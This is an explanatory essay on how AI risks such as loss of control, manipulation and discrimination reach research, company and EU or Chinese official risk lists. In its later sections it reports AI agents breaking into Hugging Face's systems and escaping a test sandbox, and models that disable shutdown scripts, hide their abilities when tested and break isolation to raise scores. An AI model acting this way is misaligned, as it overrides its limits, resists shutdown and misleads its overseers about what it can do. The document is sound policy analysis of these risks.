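# How Neglected AI Risks Get onto Official and Industry Risk Lists

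## What does it mean for an AI risk to be recognised?

A risk list for artificial intelligence (AI) is a document or database that sorts the harms AI might cause into named categories, such as cyberattacks, discrimination or the loss of human control over a model. Academics, companies, standards bodies and governments all write them. Developers use the lists to decide what to test new models for, and regulators use them to decide what to ask developers about. Every list leaves something out. A neglected risk is a hazard that people have described publicly but that is missing from most of the lists in use at the time. Some hazards are eventually added. Child sexual abuse material, harm to public mental health and the manipulation of people's beliefs are each now on at least one official list. How much a listing matters depends on the list and on which part of it the hazard appears in.

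### Four kinds of list

A research taxonomy is a classification that scholars publish to organise a scattered subject. Weidinger and colleagues published one in 2022. Nobody has to act on the entries in a taxonomy, and it has influence through other writers who use it. For example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the categories for a much larger catalogue on Weidinger and colleagues' scheme and an older one by Yampolskiy, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory.

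That catalogue, the AI Risk Repository, is a public database that its maintainers update as new sources appear. The public version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, links each of more than 1,700 entries to the paper it came from, with quotations and page numbers. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, suggest that companies use its subdomains (the narrower headings under which it files risks) as a checklist in design reviews, and that auditors build test scenarios from its entries. No rule requires companies to do this. The team did not record how likely or severe each harm is, so the repository lists risks without ranking them.

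Developer frameworks are policies in which a company names the severe risks it tests its models for and commits to a response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI measures these capabilities at every deployment the policy covers and sets two thresholds for each. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches the High threshold, and during development if it reaches the Critical threshold.

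An entry of this kind can create a lot of work for a company and change the terms on which it releases a model, without preventing the release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and kept many of the model's workloads on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

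Official risk lists are sets of AI risks that a government, regulator or international body names in a law, code, standard or piece of guidance. One example is in the European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025, which adds detail to the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI models. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many systems. The Act requires providers of the most advanced ones to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities. The Act is vague about how to do this, so the Code gives a method, and companies can choose whether to sign it. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have an incentive to sign because EU regulators will assume that those adhering to the Code comply with the Act. If the Code's safety chapter lists a risk, a signatory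 may have to let outside evaluators test its model for that risk, report to the EU's AI Office, and delay the model's launch until the company has judged the risk acceptable.

### From a mention to a duty

A risk's level of recognition is how much its entry obliges someone to do. The lowest level is a mention in research, which obliges nobody to do anything. Next is an example on an official list, which companies have to consider. Above that are risks that companies must assess, and at the top are practices that the law bans, such as social scoring under the AI Act. One list can contain entries at different levels, so knowing that a risk is "in the Code" or "in OpenAI's framework" is not enough to establish its level.

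Concentration of power means a small group using AI to gain or keep power that others can no longer check. The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, lists it as an example, so a signatory does not always have to analyse it in full. A signatory draws on the examples to list risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, then considers the nature and sources of each. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. If a company considers concentration of power and concludes in good faith that it fails any of these conditions, the company does not have to write a scenario, run a test or set a limit. If the risk meets all three, the company must analyse it in full, though it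 may choose another way to decide what is acceptable when graded capability levels do not suit the problem.

Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, is exempt from this filter. It is one of four "specified" systemic risks that signatories must always assess (the others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation). They must write scenarios for it, run state-of-the-art evaluations, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and may not use other criteria instead. If the result is unacceptable, they may not proceed until they have reduced the risk and assessed it again.

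Loss of control was itself once recognised only at a lower level. *Recital 110* of the AI Act mentions unintended problems of control, but recitals are part of the explanatory preamble and create no duties on their own. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024 and the Code on 10 July 2025, so loss of control went from a mention to a duty in two days less than a year.

OpenAI's policy makes a similar distinction. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irremediable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A harm counts as new if nobody could bring it about with the tools of about 2021. A harm that builds slowly and that people could still correct would fail the last criterion, however large it grew. Capabilities that don't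 meet all five criteria can become Research Categories, which OpenAI studies and tries to learn to measure, but without the full set of thresholds and safeguards.

An entry can also be demoted, meaning that it moves from the mandatory part of a list to the optional part or to a different instrument. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI split up an older category, Model Autonomy. Self-improvement stayed among the Tracked Categories, while a model's ability to replicate and sustain itself moved to the Research Categories.

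Requiring companies to list a risk does not guarantee that they will assess it fully. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets legal requirements in the EU and California, lists all four risks specified in the Code, partly in the Code's own words. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of them. For the fourth, harmful manipulation, it calls its approach "exploratory", publishes no risk tiers, and argues that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it. That may well be right for influence operations, which depend on what many users do over time. But the Code requires tiers for every specified risk, so OpenAI's published practice on manipulation falls short of it.

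### What the lists leave out

A hazard with no entry at any level gets none of this attention, and such gaps are common. For the first edition of the repository, in 2024, the MIT team checked 43 frameworks against the 23 subdomains of risk it had identified across them. MIT CSAIL reported that the average framework mentioned 34% of the subdomains. The most comprehensive, by Gabriel and colleagues, mentioned 70%. The team had excluded frameworks about a single sector or type of risk, so these gaps are in lists meant to be broad. A company that relied on a typical list would miss about two thirds of the subdomains, though the count does not measure how much the missing risks matter.

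### Routes onto a list

A route is the chain of events and actors by which a risk moves from one level of recognition to another. Seven of them come up repeatedly:

- an incident, where an AI system causes harm or nearly does, and the people who keep a list react. Signatories to the EU Code have to reassess their frameworks if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are not acceptable, so for them part of this route is built in;
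- litigation, where a lawsuit puts a company's conduct on the record and gives it a financial reason to change;
- advocacy by campaigners, affected families or scientists;
- a dedicated report on one hazard, which can hand officials a definition and a body of evidence;
- a repository, which shows list-makers what others have included and they have not;
- regulatory drafting, where officials or appointed experts write a text and revise it in response to comments. The safety chapter of the EU Code took nine months and several rounds of this;
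- borrowing from another list.

Borrowing is often the easiest to prove, because it shows in wording and footnotes. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria. OpenAI's later definitions of cyber offence and of weapons risks follow the EU Code almost phrase for phrase. The Code's drafters acknowledge that they took "international approaches" into account when they chose the four specified risks, but they do not identify which approach contributed which risk.

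The routes also overlap. A lawsuit usually follows an incident, campaigners may cite a report, and comments on a draft may then mention both the lawsuit and the campaign. When a historian credits one route with the whole result, the choice often depends on where in the record they started reading.

### Counting the lag

The same difficulty affects any claim about speed. Lag is the time from a stated starting point, either the first clear description of a hazard or a triggering event, to a stated level of recognition. In an invented example, AI tools that translate medicine labels get the dose wrong. A researcher describes the problem in March 2019, and the errors harm several patients in June 2023. A regulator names the hazard as an example in guidance in July 2024 and makes assessment compulsory in January 2026.

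| Starting point | Until named as an example | Until assessment is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| First description, March 2019 | 64 months | 82 months |
| Harm to patients, June 2023 | 13 months | 31 months |

All four figures are correct, but the largest is more than six times the smallest, so someone defending the regulator could quote 13 months and a critic could quote 82. Counting from the description measures how long a warning went without effect, while counting from the injuries measures how fast officials moved once the harm was visible and leaves out the four years in which they might have prevented it. The starting point can also be disputed, because early descriptions are often vague and a critic will tend to accept a vaguer one. For hazards that have not yet reached the level in question, there is only a minimum lag, which grows every month. Leaving those hazards out makes recognition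 look quicker than it is.

### After an event, or because of it?

The dates in the invented case would be the same whether or not the injuries had prompted the regulator's guidance. Pharmacies everywhere might have adopted label translators by 2023, which would have made accidents more likely and also brought the tools to the regulator's attention. The regulator might then have issued the guidance in July 2024 even if no one had been injured.

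OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 are a real example of this problem. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the new rules to a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article's summary links them to Astra approaching the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI gave both as separate reasons and added a third, rapid progress in its internal research. It did not indicate whether any one of them would have been enough to prompt the changes.

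Some of the individual steps are easier to link to a cause. OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It widened its monitoring of Astra after its judgement of 7 August. The company attributes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to the developments together. The breach cannot explain why cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list, because the company was already tracking that risk in April 2025. In 2026 OpenAI changed how it treated a risk it had already recognised.

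Sometimes there is better evidence of why a risk was added than the order of events. Successive drafts can show whether an entry was there before the event that supposedly produced it, and distinctive wording can show where the entry came from. List-makers may also give their reasons. Signatories to the EU Code, for example, have to attach a changelog to each new version of their framework, describing how and why they changed it. Stated reasons can be misleading, since a company may prefer to present a reaction to a scandal as foresight, or may cite a well-known incident to justify a change it had already planned. If several bodies added the same risk at about the same time, and only some of them had been exposed to a lawsuit or campaign, then the lawsuit or campaign is probably not the main explanation.

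## How did loss of control reach the EU AI Act?

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that a machine can act faster than the people running it can follow. If they cannot step in once it has started, Wiener argued, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task, including the design of machines. It could build a better successor, which could then do the same. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

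In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why a capable AI system could resist its operators even if nobody had built hostility into it. More resources help with almost any goal, and a machine cannot reach its goal once people have switched it off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed addressing this by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction.

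The European Commission left loss of control out of the AI Act it proposed on 21 April 2021. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the proposal as mainly a set of product rules for the single market. The Commission sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, banned a few uses, and applied most of the duties to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. That works for a biased hiring tool, which has an intended purpose, a seller and an employer who uses it, but loss of control depends on what a model can do, whatever the customer bought it for. The closest provision required that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, for instance with a stop button, but the Commission didn't consider that a system might prevent them from doing so.

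### General-purpose models enter the draft

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The first calls for such rules came that August, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). In November 2021, Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. It proposed leaving general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone used them for a high-risk purpose, as Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records. France, which had taken over the presidency, reversed this on 13 May 2022 by proposing some duties for the makers of any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose (Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) quotes the text).

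The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, had wanted this change since the first draft, according to Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*. That is the institute's own account of its success, but NEWS.am, relaying a Politico report, also noted that most people agreed the institute had been effective in Brussels, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. ChatGPT cannot explain France's move, because OpenAI released it more than six months later.

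At this stage, though, the institute's public argument was about who should be responsible for safety. In its position paper, quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), it pointed out that general-purpose software spreads to new uses faster than the EU can pass laws. It wanted the creators of these systems to share responsibility with the European companies building on them. Ten civil society groups made a similar case that October, in a letter excerpted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). They wanted developers and users to share the duties according to their control over the system, their resources and their capabilities. The institute won a rule about supply chains in 2022, but it may have hoped that a chapter on general-purpose models would one day cover more extreme risks.

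### The public statements of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December, too early to take much account of ChatGPT, but Parliament was still writing its own. Gstrein and colleagues report that the popularity of these systems surprised EU legislators and started a debate about whether such systems needed specific laws.

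On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This time the text mentioned loss of control. The signatories, including Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament, including its two lead negotiators on the AI Act, replied publicly. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its core message, promised rules for "foundation models" (Parliament's term for large general-purpose models), and called for an international summit.

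The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. It did not mention control or explain how AI might cause extinction. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host a summit on AI safety. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the statement in her annual speech to Parliament.

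This attention did not immediately change the law. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, after both statements. Its article on foundation models required developers to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but did not list loss of control. Members had seen ChatGPT and read the letter, and still chose to describe the dangers in terms already familiar in EU law.

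### Was the risk too speculative to list?

Many researchers thought Parliament was right to concentrate on familiar harms. Within days of the March letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that its signatories focused on hypothetical future dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. Politico, as relayed by NEWS.am, reported a similar worry that the Future of Life Institute's lobbying might draw attention away from pressing threats and toward unlikely ones.

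These critics also wanted general-purpose models to be regulated. Gebru was among the experts behind an April 2023 policy brief, the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, which more than 50 organisations and individuals supported. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, who also backed it, urged people to focus on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype", according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. He said companies would certainly use chatbots in fields such as healthcare and banking. People who disagreed about extinction could therefore support the same chapter of the Act, so it is hard to credit either camp with the chapter.

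Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied to the complaint about distraction that societies can manage several risks at once. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed to companies' move towards systems that act and pursue goals on their own, and warned that the results could include large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. If the loss would be irreversible, regulators cannot wait for it to happen before writing a rule. That is a good reason to act early, but it applies to any hazard that someone calls irreversible, so it cannot replace evidence that the hazard is real.

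There is far more of that evidence now than in 2023. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a UN scientific panel concluded that although people stopped the July incident, this offers no assurance that they could control more capable systems.

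How far this answers the objection depends on the definition of loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the definition in the EU's Code of Practice and a stricter one from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs. Under the stricter definition, systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The July incident arguably met the Code's definition for a while, since people could not reliably direct the agents, but it did not meet the stricter one, because people regained control. In any case, the EU's negotiators had none of this evidence in 2023, so it cannot explain what they did.

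### Where the words of recital 110 came from

Two international documents appeared within days of each other that autumn. On 30 October 2023 the G7 issued its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code that lists risks developers should test for. Inflection AI, which supported the code, noted in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that it built on promises companies had made at the White House in July. Those promises already included testing whether models could copy themselves.

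Sunak's summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later. The EU and the 28 countries represented, including China and the United States, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and listed unintended problems of control as one possible source.

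By then the AI Act was in its last round of negotiations, and general-purpose models were one of the main points in dispute. On 28 November, Spain, which held the Council presidency, sent the other governments a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It contained a first definition of systemic risk, which covered serious harm to national security, public health and society as a whole. Spain described the duties on developers as "very limited", and codes of practice would fill in the detail, "taking into account international approaches". The annex on general-purpose models did not mention loss of control. Days before the final meeting, Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach.

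The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. By then the text included a recital on systemic risks, number 110 in the final Act, which stated that "international approaches" had so far identified a set of risks needing attention. The table compares those risks with the ones in the two documents from the previous autumn.

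| Recital 110 | Bletchley Declaration | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Identical | Nothing equivalent |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to making weapons | Biotechnology, as an area of concern | Almost identical |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Cybersecurity, as an area of concern | Almost identical, with a remark about defensive uses |
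| Interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Nothing equivalent | Almost identical |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Nothing equivalent | Identical |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Fairness and bias mitigation, in general terms | Similar wording |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democracy and human rights | Disinformation and privacy, in general terms | Similar wording, in a different order |
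| A chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community | Nothing equivalent | Identical |

The last seven entries follow the order of the G7's list, and both lists omit the comma after "design" in "weapons development, design acquisition, or use". In the entry on cyberattacks, the version that the European Commission publishes has "the ways in vulnerability discovery", without the word "which" after "in". This looks like an error made while rearranging the G7's sentence. The Bletchley phrase comes before these seven entries, as if a drafter had taken the G7's list and added one item at the top.

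The recital almost certainly borrowed the phrase from Bletchley. Without Bletchley, it would still have mentioned self-replication, which is one way to lose control of AI, but probably not loss of control in general. It is unclear from the wording who chose the phrase or whether anyone objected. It was probably easy to accept. France, Germany and Italy were resisting stricter rules for these models, but all three belong to the G7 and had been at Bletchley. To object, they would have had to argue against language they had endorsed a few weeks earlier.

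It is uncertain exactly when the phrase was added. It was missing from Spain's annex in November and present in March. But Spain's note had placeholders for recitals that nobody had yet written or attached, so a draft may have existed elsewhere.

The phrase's placement in a recital also mattered, because a recital creates no duty on its own. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that recitals cannot justify departing from them. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which does not list those risks. A developer that ignored loss of control might still break Article 55 if a regulator or court decided that loss of control met the Act's definition of a systemic risk, and the recital would be a strong argument that it does. The same is true of bias and disinformation. The critics' fear that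 a speculative risk would crowd out present ones had not come true at this stage, since the recital listed both kinds together with the same legal weight.

### China's framework

China named the risk two months after the EU published the Act. Its main AI standards committee, TC260, released the first version of a national framework on 9 September 2024, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), the last of the "ethical risks" is that AI becomes uncontrollable in the future. The committee described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. (It used the words "loss of control" elsewhere, for ordinary malfunctions in areas such as finance and transport.)

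TC260 cited no study or incident for this entry, and the measures it recommended hardly addressed the risk. For ethical risks, it recommended filtering data to prevent discrimination and setting up emergency controls for AI in key sectors. Chinese experts also had not agreed on what loss of control over AI meant. The following year, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing.

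In Version 2.0, released in September 2025, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle, The Straits Times reports. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They stress that the framework isn't binding, but expect China to turn it into technical standards faster than the United States does with similar guidance. In May 2026, in guidelines for AI agents, the internet regulator and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

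Loss of control was on China's official risk list for two years before TC260, the committee that writes the list, cited any incidents to support including it. The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has a box on unintended autonomous behaviour, based on what TC260 calls industry reports. It says some models had disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, and others had hidden their abilities when they detected a test. It also says some had broken out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems. TC260 named no company, but the last example closely resembles the Hugging Face intrusion two months earlier.

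It is harder to say why China listed loss of control. Chinese officials had been at Bletchley, but TC260 did not reuse the declaration's wording. Three prominent Chinese academics, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, co-wrote a paper with Bengio and others that appeared in *Science* in May 2024, less than four months before the framework. The three academics may have influenced the framework, but it does not refer to their paper.

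### What made the difference

China had no equivalent of the lobbying in Brussels and no AI Act to finish, yet it listed the risk just over ten months after Bletchley. This suggests the EU would soon have recognised loss of control somewhere even without the Future of Life Institute's campaign over the Act. China and the EU had both watched the same models improve and heard the same warnings from scientists, and outsiders cannot separate those two influences.

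Within the EU, the campaign of 2021 and 2022 helped to bring general-purpose models into the draft. It may only have sped up their inclusion, since ChatGPT would probably have led to it a year later. The statements of 2023 did more to get loss of control in particular into the Act, because they helped to create the summit that produced the phrase. However, Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement, and might have called a summit without it.

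Better technology made politicians willing to listen, but Parliament's text of June 2023 is good evidence that this was not enough to get the risk named. The timing of the negotiations explains most of the rest. If the EU had finished the Act in October 2023, the negotiators would have had no Bletchley phrase to copy. Instead, they could add loss of control in the last months before the Act's publication, more than 60 years after Wiener's article, without having to settle whether it was speculative. They added it without a definition, a test or a threshold, which the Code of Practice had to supply.

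## How did the EU Code of Practice arrive at its four mandatory risks?

Article 56 of the AI Act provides for a code of practice to identify the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. In autumn 2024 the European Commission appointed independent experts to write the code. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks, and Bengio chaired another on technical safeguards.

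In the table, a risk is mandatory if signatories had to treat it as systemic whatever their own analysis found. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), dated 14 November, had six mandatory risks. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dated 19 December, had five, and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 11 March, had four. The experts kept the same four in the final Code of 10 July.

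| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory, under its old name | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
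| Manipulation | Mandatory, with persuasion | Mandatory, if large-scale and harmful | Mandatory, if harmful | Mandatory, if harmful |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Example to consider |
| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII) | Open question | To consider | Optional | Example to consider |
| Number of mandatory risks | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

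### How the wording changed

In November the experts described loss of control in one line, as the inability to control powerful autonomous models. In December they renamed it "loss of human oversight", without explaining why, and gave examples such as models that evade oversight or tend to deceive. In March they restored the original name because respondents had found it clearer. It also fits the worry better, because it includes models that people can't stop however closely they watch, while poor oversight could just mean that nobody was paying attention.

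The definition also became easier to meet. The December and March versions covered an uncontrollable model only if it could result in a threat to public safety or security (a large-scale one, in March) or another systemic risk. The final Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, drops that condition and requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Under the March wording, OpenAI might have argued that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 threatened one company and not the public. That argument would matter under the final wording only for judging how severe the risk was.

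Automated AI research began as a mandatory risk of its own, because it could speed up development and lead to unpredictable models. Hugging Face objected in *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its comments on the November draft, that this was not a hazard but at most a factor that could make other risks worse. A week later, the experts moved it into loss of human oversight and wrote that capabilities are not risks in themselves. That matches Hugging Face's point, but the experts had 354 responses to the November draft and did not say whose they had followed. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a separate category, whereas under the Code a company can treat it as one of the ways people might lose control.

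The experts rewrote the manipulation entry more than any other. In November it covered persuasion, disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the American digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, replied that every political or advertising campaign is an attempt to persuade, and that people's views of what counts as disinformation often depend on their politics. In December the experts removed persuasion from the title and disinformation from the description, but kept election interference and coordinated campaigns.

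The March draft shifted the entry's focus from public debate to individual decisions. It covered models that lead people, particularly over a long conversation, to make choices they would not otherwise have made, causing significant harm on a large scale. Much of this language comes from the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI systems. The final version covers beliefs again as well as behaviour, and concerns the strategic targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. False content that does not amount to manipulation is now only an example to consider.

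### The tests for inclusion

The list had to fit Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact" capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. It must be significant for the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.

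Many hazards could meet these conditions, depending on how strictly one reads "specific". In November the experts asked respondents what criteria they should use, and in December they published the ones they had applied. Some restated the law. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it happens quickly or is hard to reverse. The remaining three were practical:

- coverage, meaning that major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk. The experts gave four examples: the G7's Hiroshima code, the interim version of the scientific report that Bengio chairs, an interim report by a UN advisory body, and a paper on future AI risks by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries;
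- assessability, meaning that methods for assessing the risk exist or could reasonably be developed, and that the model's developer can meaningfully apply them;
- established practice, meaning that developers, scientists or others have already shown that they can assess parts of the risk.

The experts did not say that a risk had to pass all three tests, but the tests favour risks that are already on other lists. Cyber offence, for example, easily passed all three. The G7 had listed it in 2023, which gave it coverage, and several developers had put it in their frameworks and built evaluations for it, which met the other two.

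Suppose researchers had described a new hazard that December. None of the four frameworks could have mentioned it, because all were already finished. Developers probably would not have had a test for it, since they mostly build tests for the risks on their own lists. The hazard would have stayed off the Code's mandatory list, so signatories would have had little reason to develop a test. At the next review it would still have lacked coverage and established practice, unless a university or government institute had developed a test in the meantime. The assessability test is easier to pass, because it allows for methods that nobody has developed yet.

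The coverage test can also count one judgement several times. Recital 110 took most of its risks from the Hiroshima code, so a risk that appears in both was not necessarily chosen by two groups independently. Bengio chaired one of the four reference documents and also one of the drafting groups. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field and doesn't mean anyone acted improperly, but it makes agreement between the lists weaker evidence than it seems.

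The experts deleted the practical tests in March, explaining that such considerations could change and might depend on the company. But they kept the idea behind the coverage test, and in the final Code they still cite "international approaches" and recital 110 as part of the basis for the four mandatory risks.

### Why discrimination became optional

Discrimination did well on all three practical tests. Recital 110 and the Hiroshima code both mention it, and CDT Europe cited studies that measured bias in how models dealt with job applicants, medical questions and speakers of different dialects. CDT Europe wanted the experts to broaden the entry by removing the words "large-scale" and "illegal". In December the experts kept both words and narrowed the entry further by excluding intentional misuse of models.

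In March the drafters moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". A company now had to select discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and only if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) dates the move to December, but the December draft includes discrimination among its five mandatory risks.

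The experts changed the rules on risk tiers in the same draft, which made the demotion matter more. The December draft required companies to define tiers for every systemic risk they identified, including a level they would consider unacceptable. The March draft required tiers only for the four mandatory risks. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT compared these unacceptable levels to red lines and regretted that companies would not have to draw any for fundamental rights. It also noted that outside assessors had to examine only the risks a company had selected. If a company left out discrimination, nobody had to question the omission.

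The experts gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they removed, although they called those risks serious.

The first reason depends on the word "specific". A weak model can rank job applications unfairly, so discrimination does not seem to require the most advanced capabilities. CDT replied that how widely a model is used also matters. If thousands of companies build on the same advanced model, its biases can affect all their products. CDT also cited research in which larger models showed more prejudice against African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. If that finding is right, some discrimination grows with capability, but one study of one dialect cannot show that discrimination generally does.

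The experts have the better case on the wording of the Act, because Article 3(65) requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities and treats reach only as one way for that risk to have a significant impact. The critics have the better case on what the legislators wanted, because Recital 110 names bias and discrimination, and the definition itself includes fundamental rights. According to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to the Commission, some of the Act's negotiators also rejected the narrow reading. They included Parliament's lead negotiator and representatives of the Spanish presidency, and their own letter to the Commission became public on 25 March 2025.

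The experts also seem not to have applied the narrow reading consistently. Hugging Face saw no convincing evidence that state-of-the-art performance plays a major role in problems such as misinformation on online platforms. If that is right, manipulation as the experts had described it in November might have failed the test too. Their March rewrite partly avoided this problem. Even a weak model can write false articles in bulk, but steering someone's decisions over a long conversation probably takes a more capable one. The experts could have narrowed the discrimination entry in a similar way, for example to biases that worsen as models grow, but they moved the whole entry instead.

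Their second reason, that other laws cover the ground, is weaker. They pointed to the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, and to three other EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT went through all four and found gaps in each:

- Under the AI Act, a firm that sells hiring software has to manage the risks of its product, but only those it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving customers information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the firm may be unable to fix it. If the product is outside the Act's high-risk categories, the firm does not have this duty at all.
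- How far the GDPR applies to a model depends on the case, and regulators were still working out the details.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
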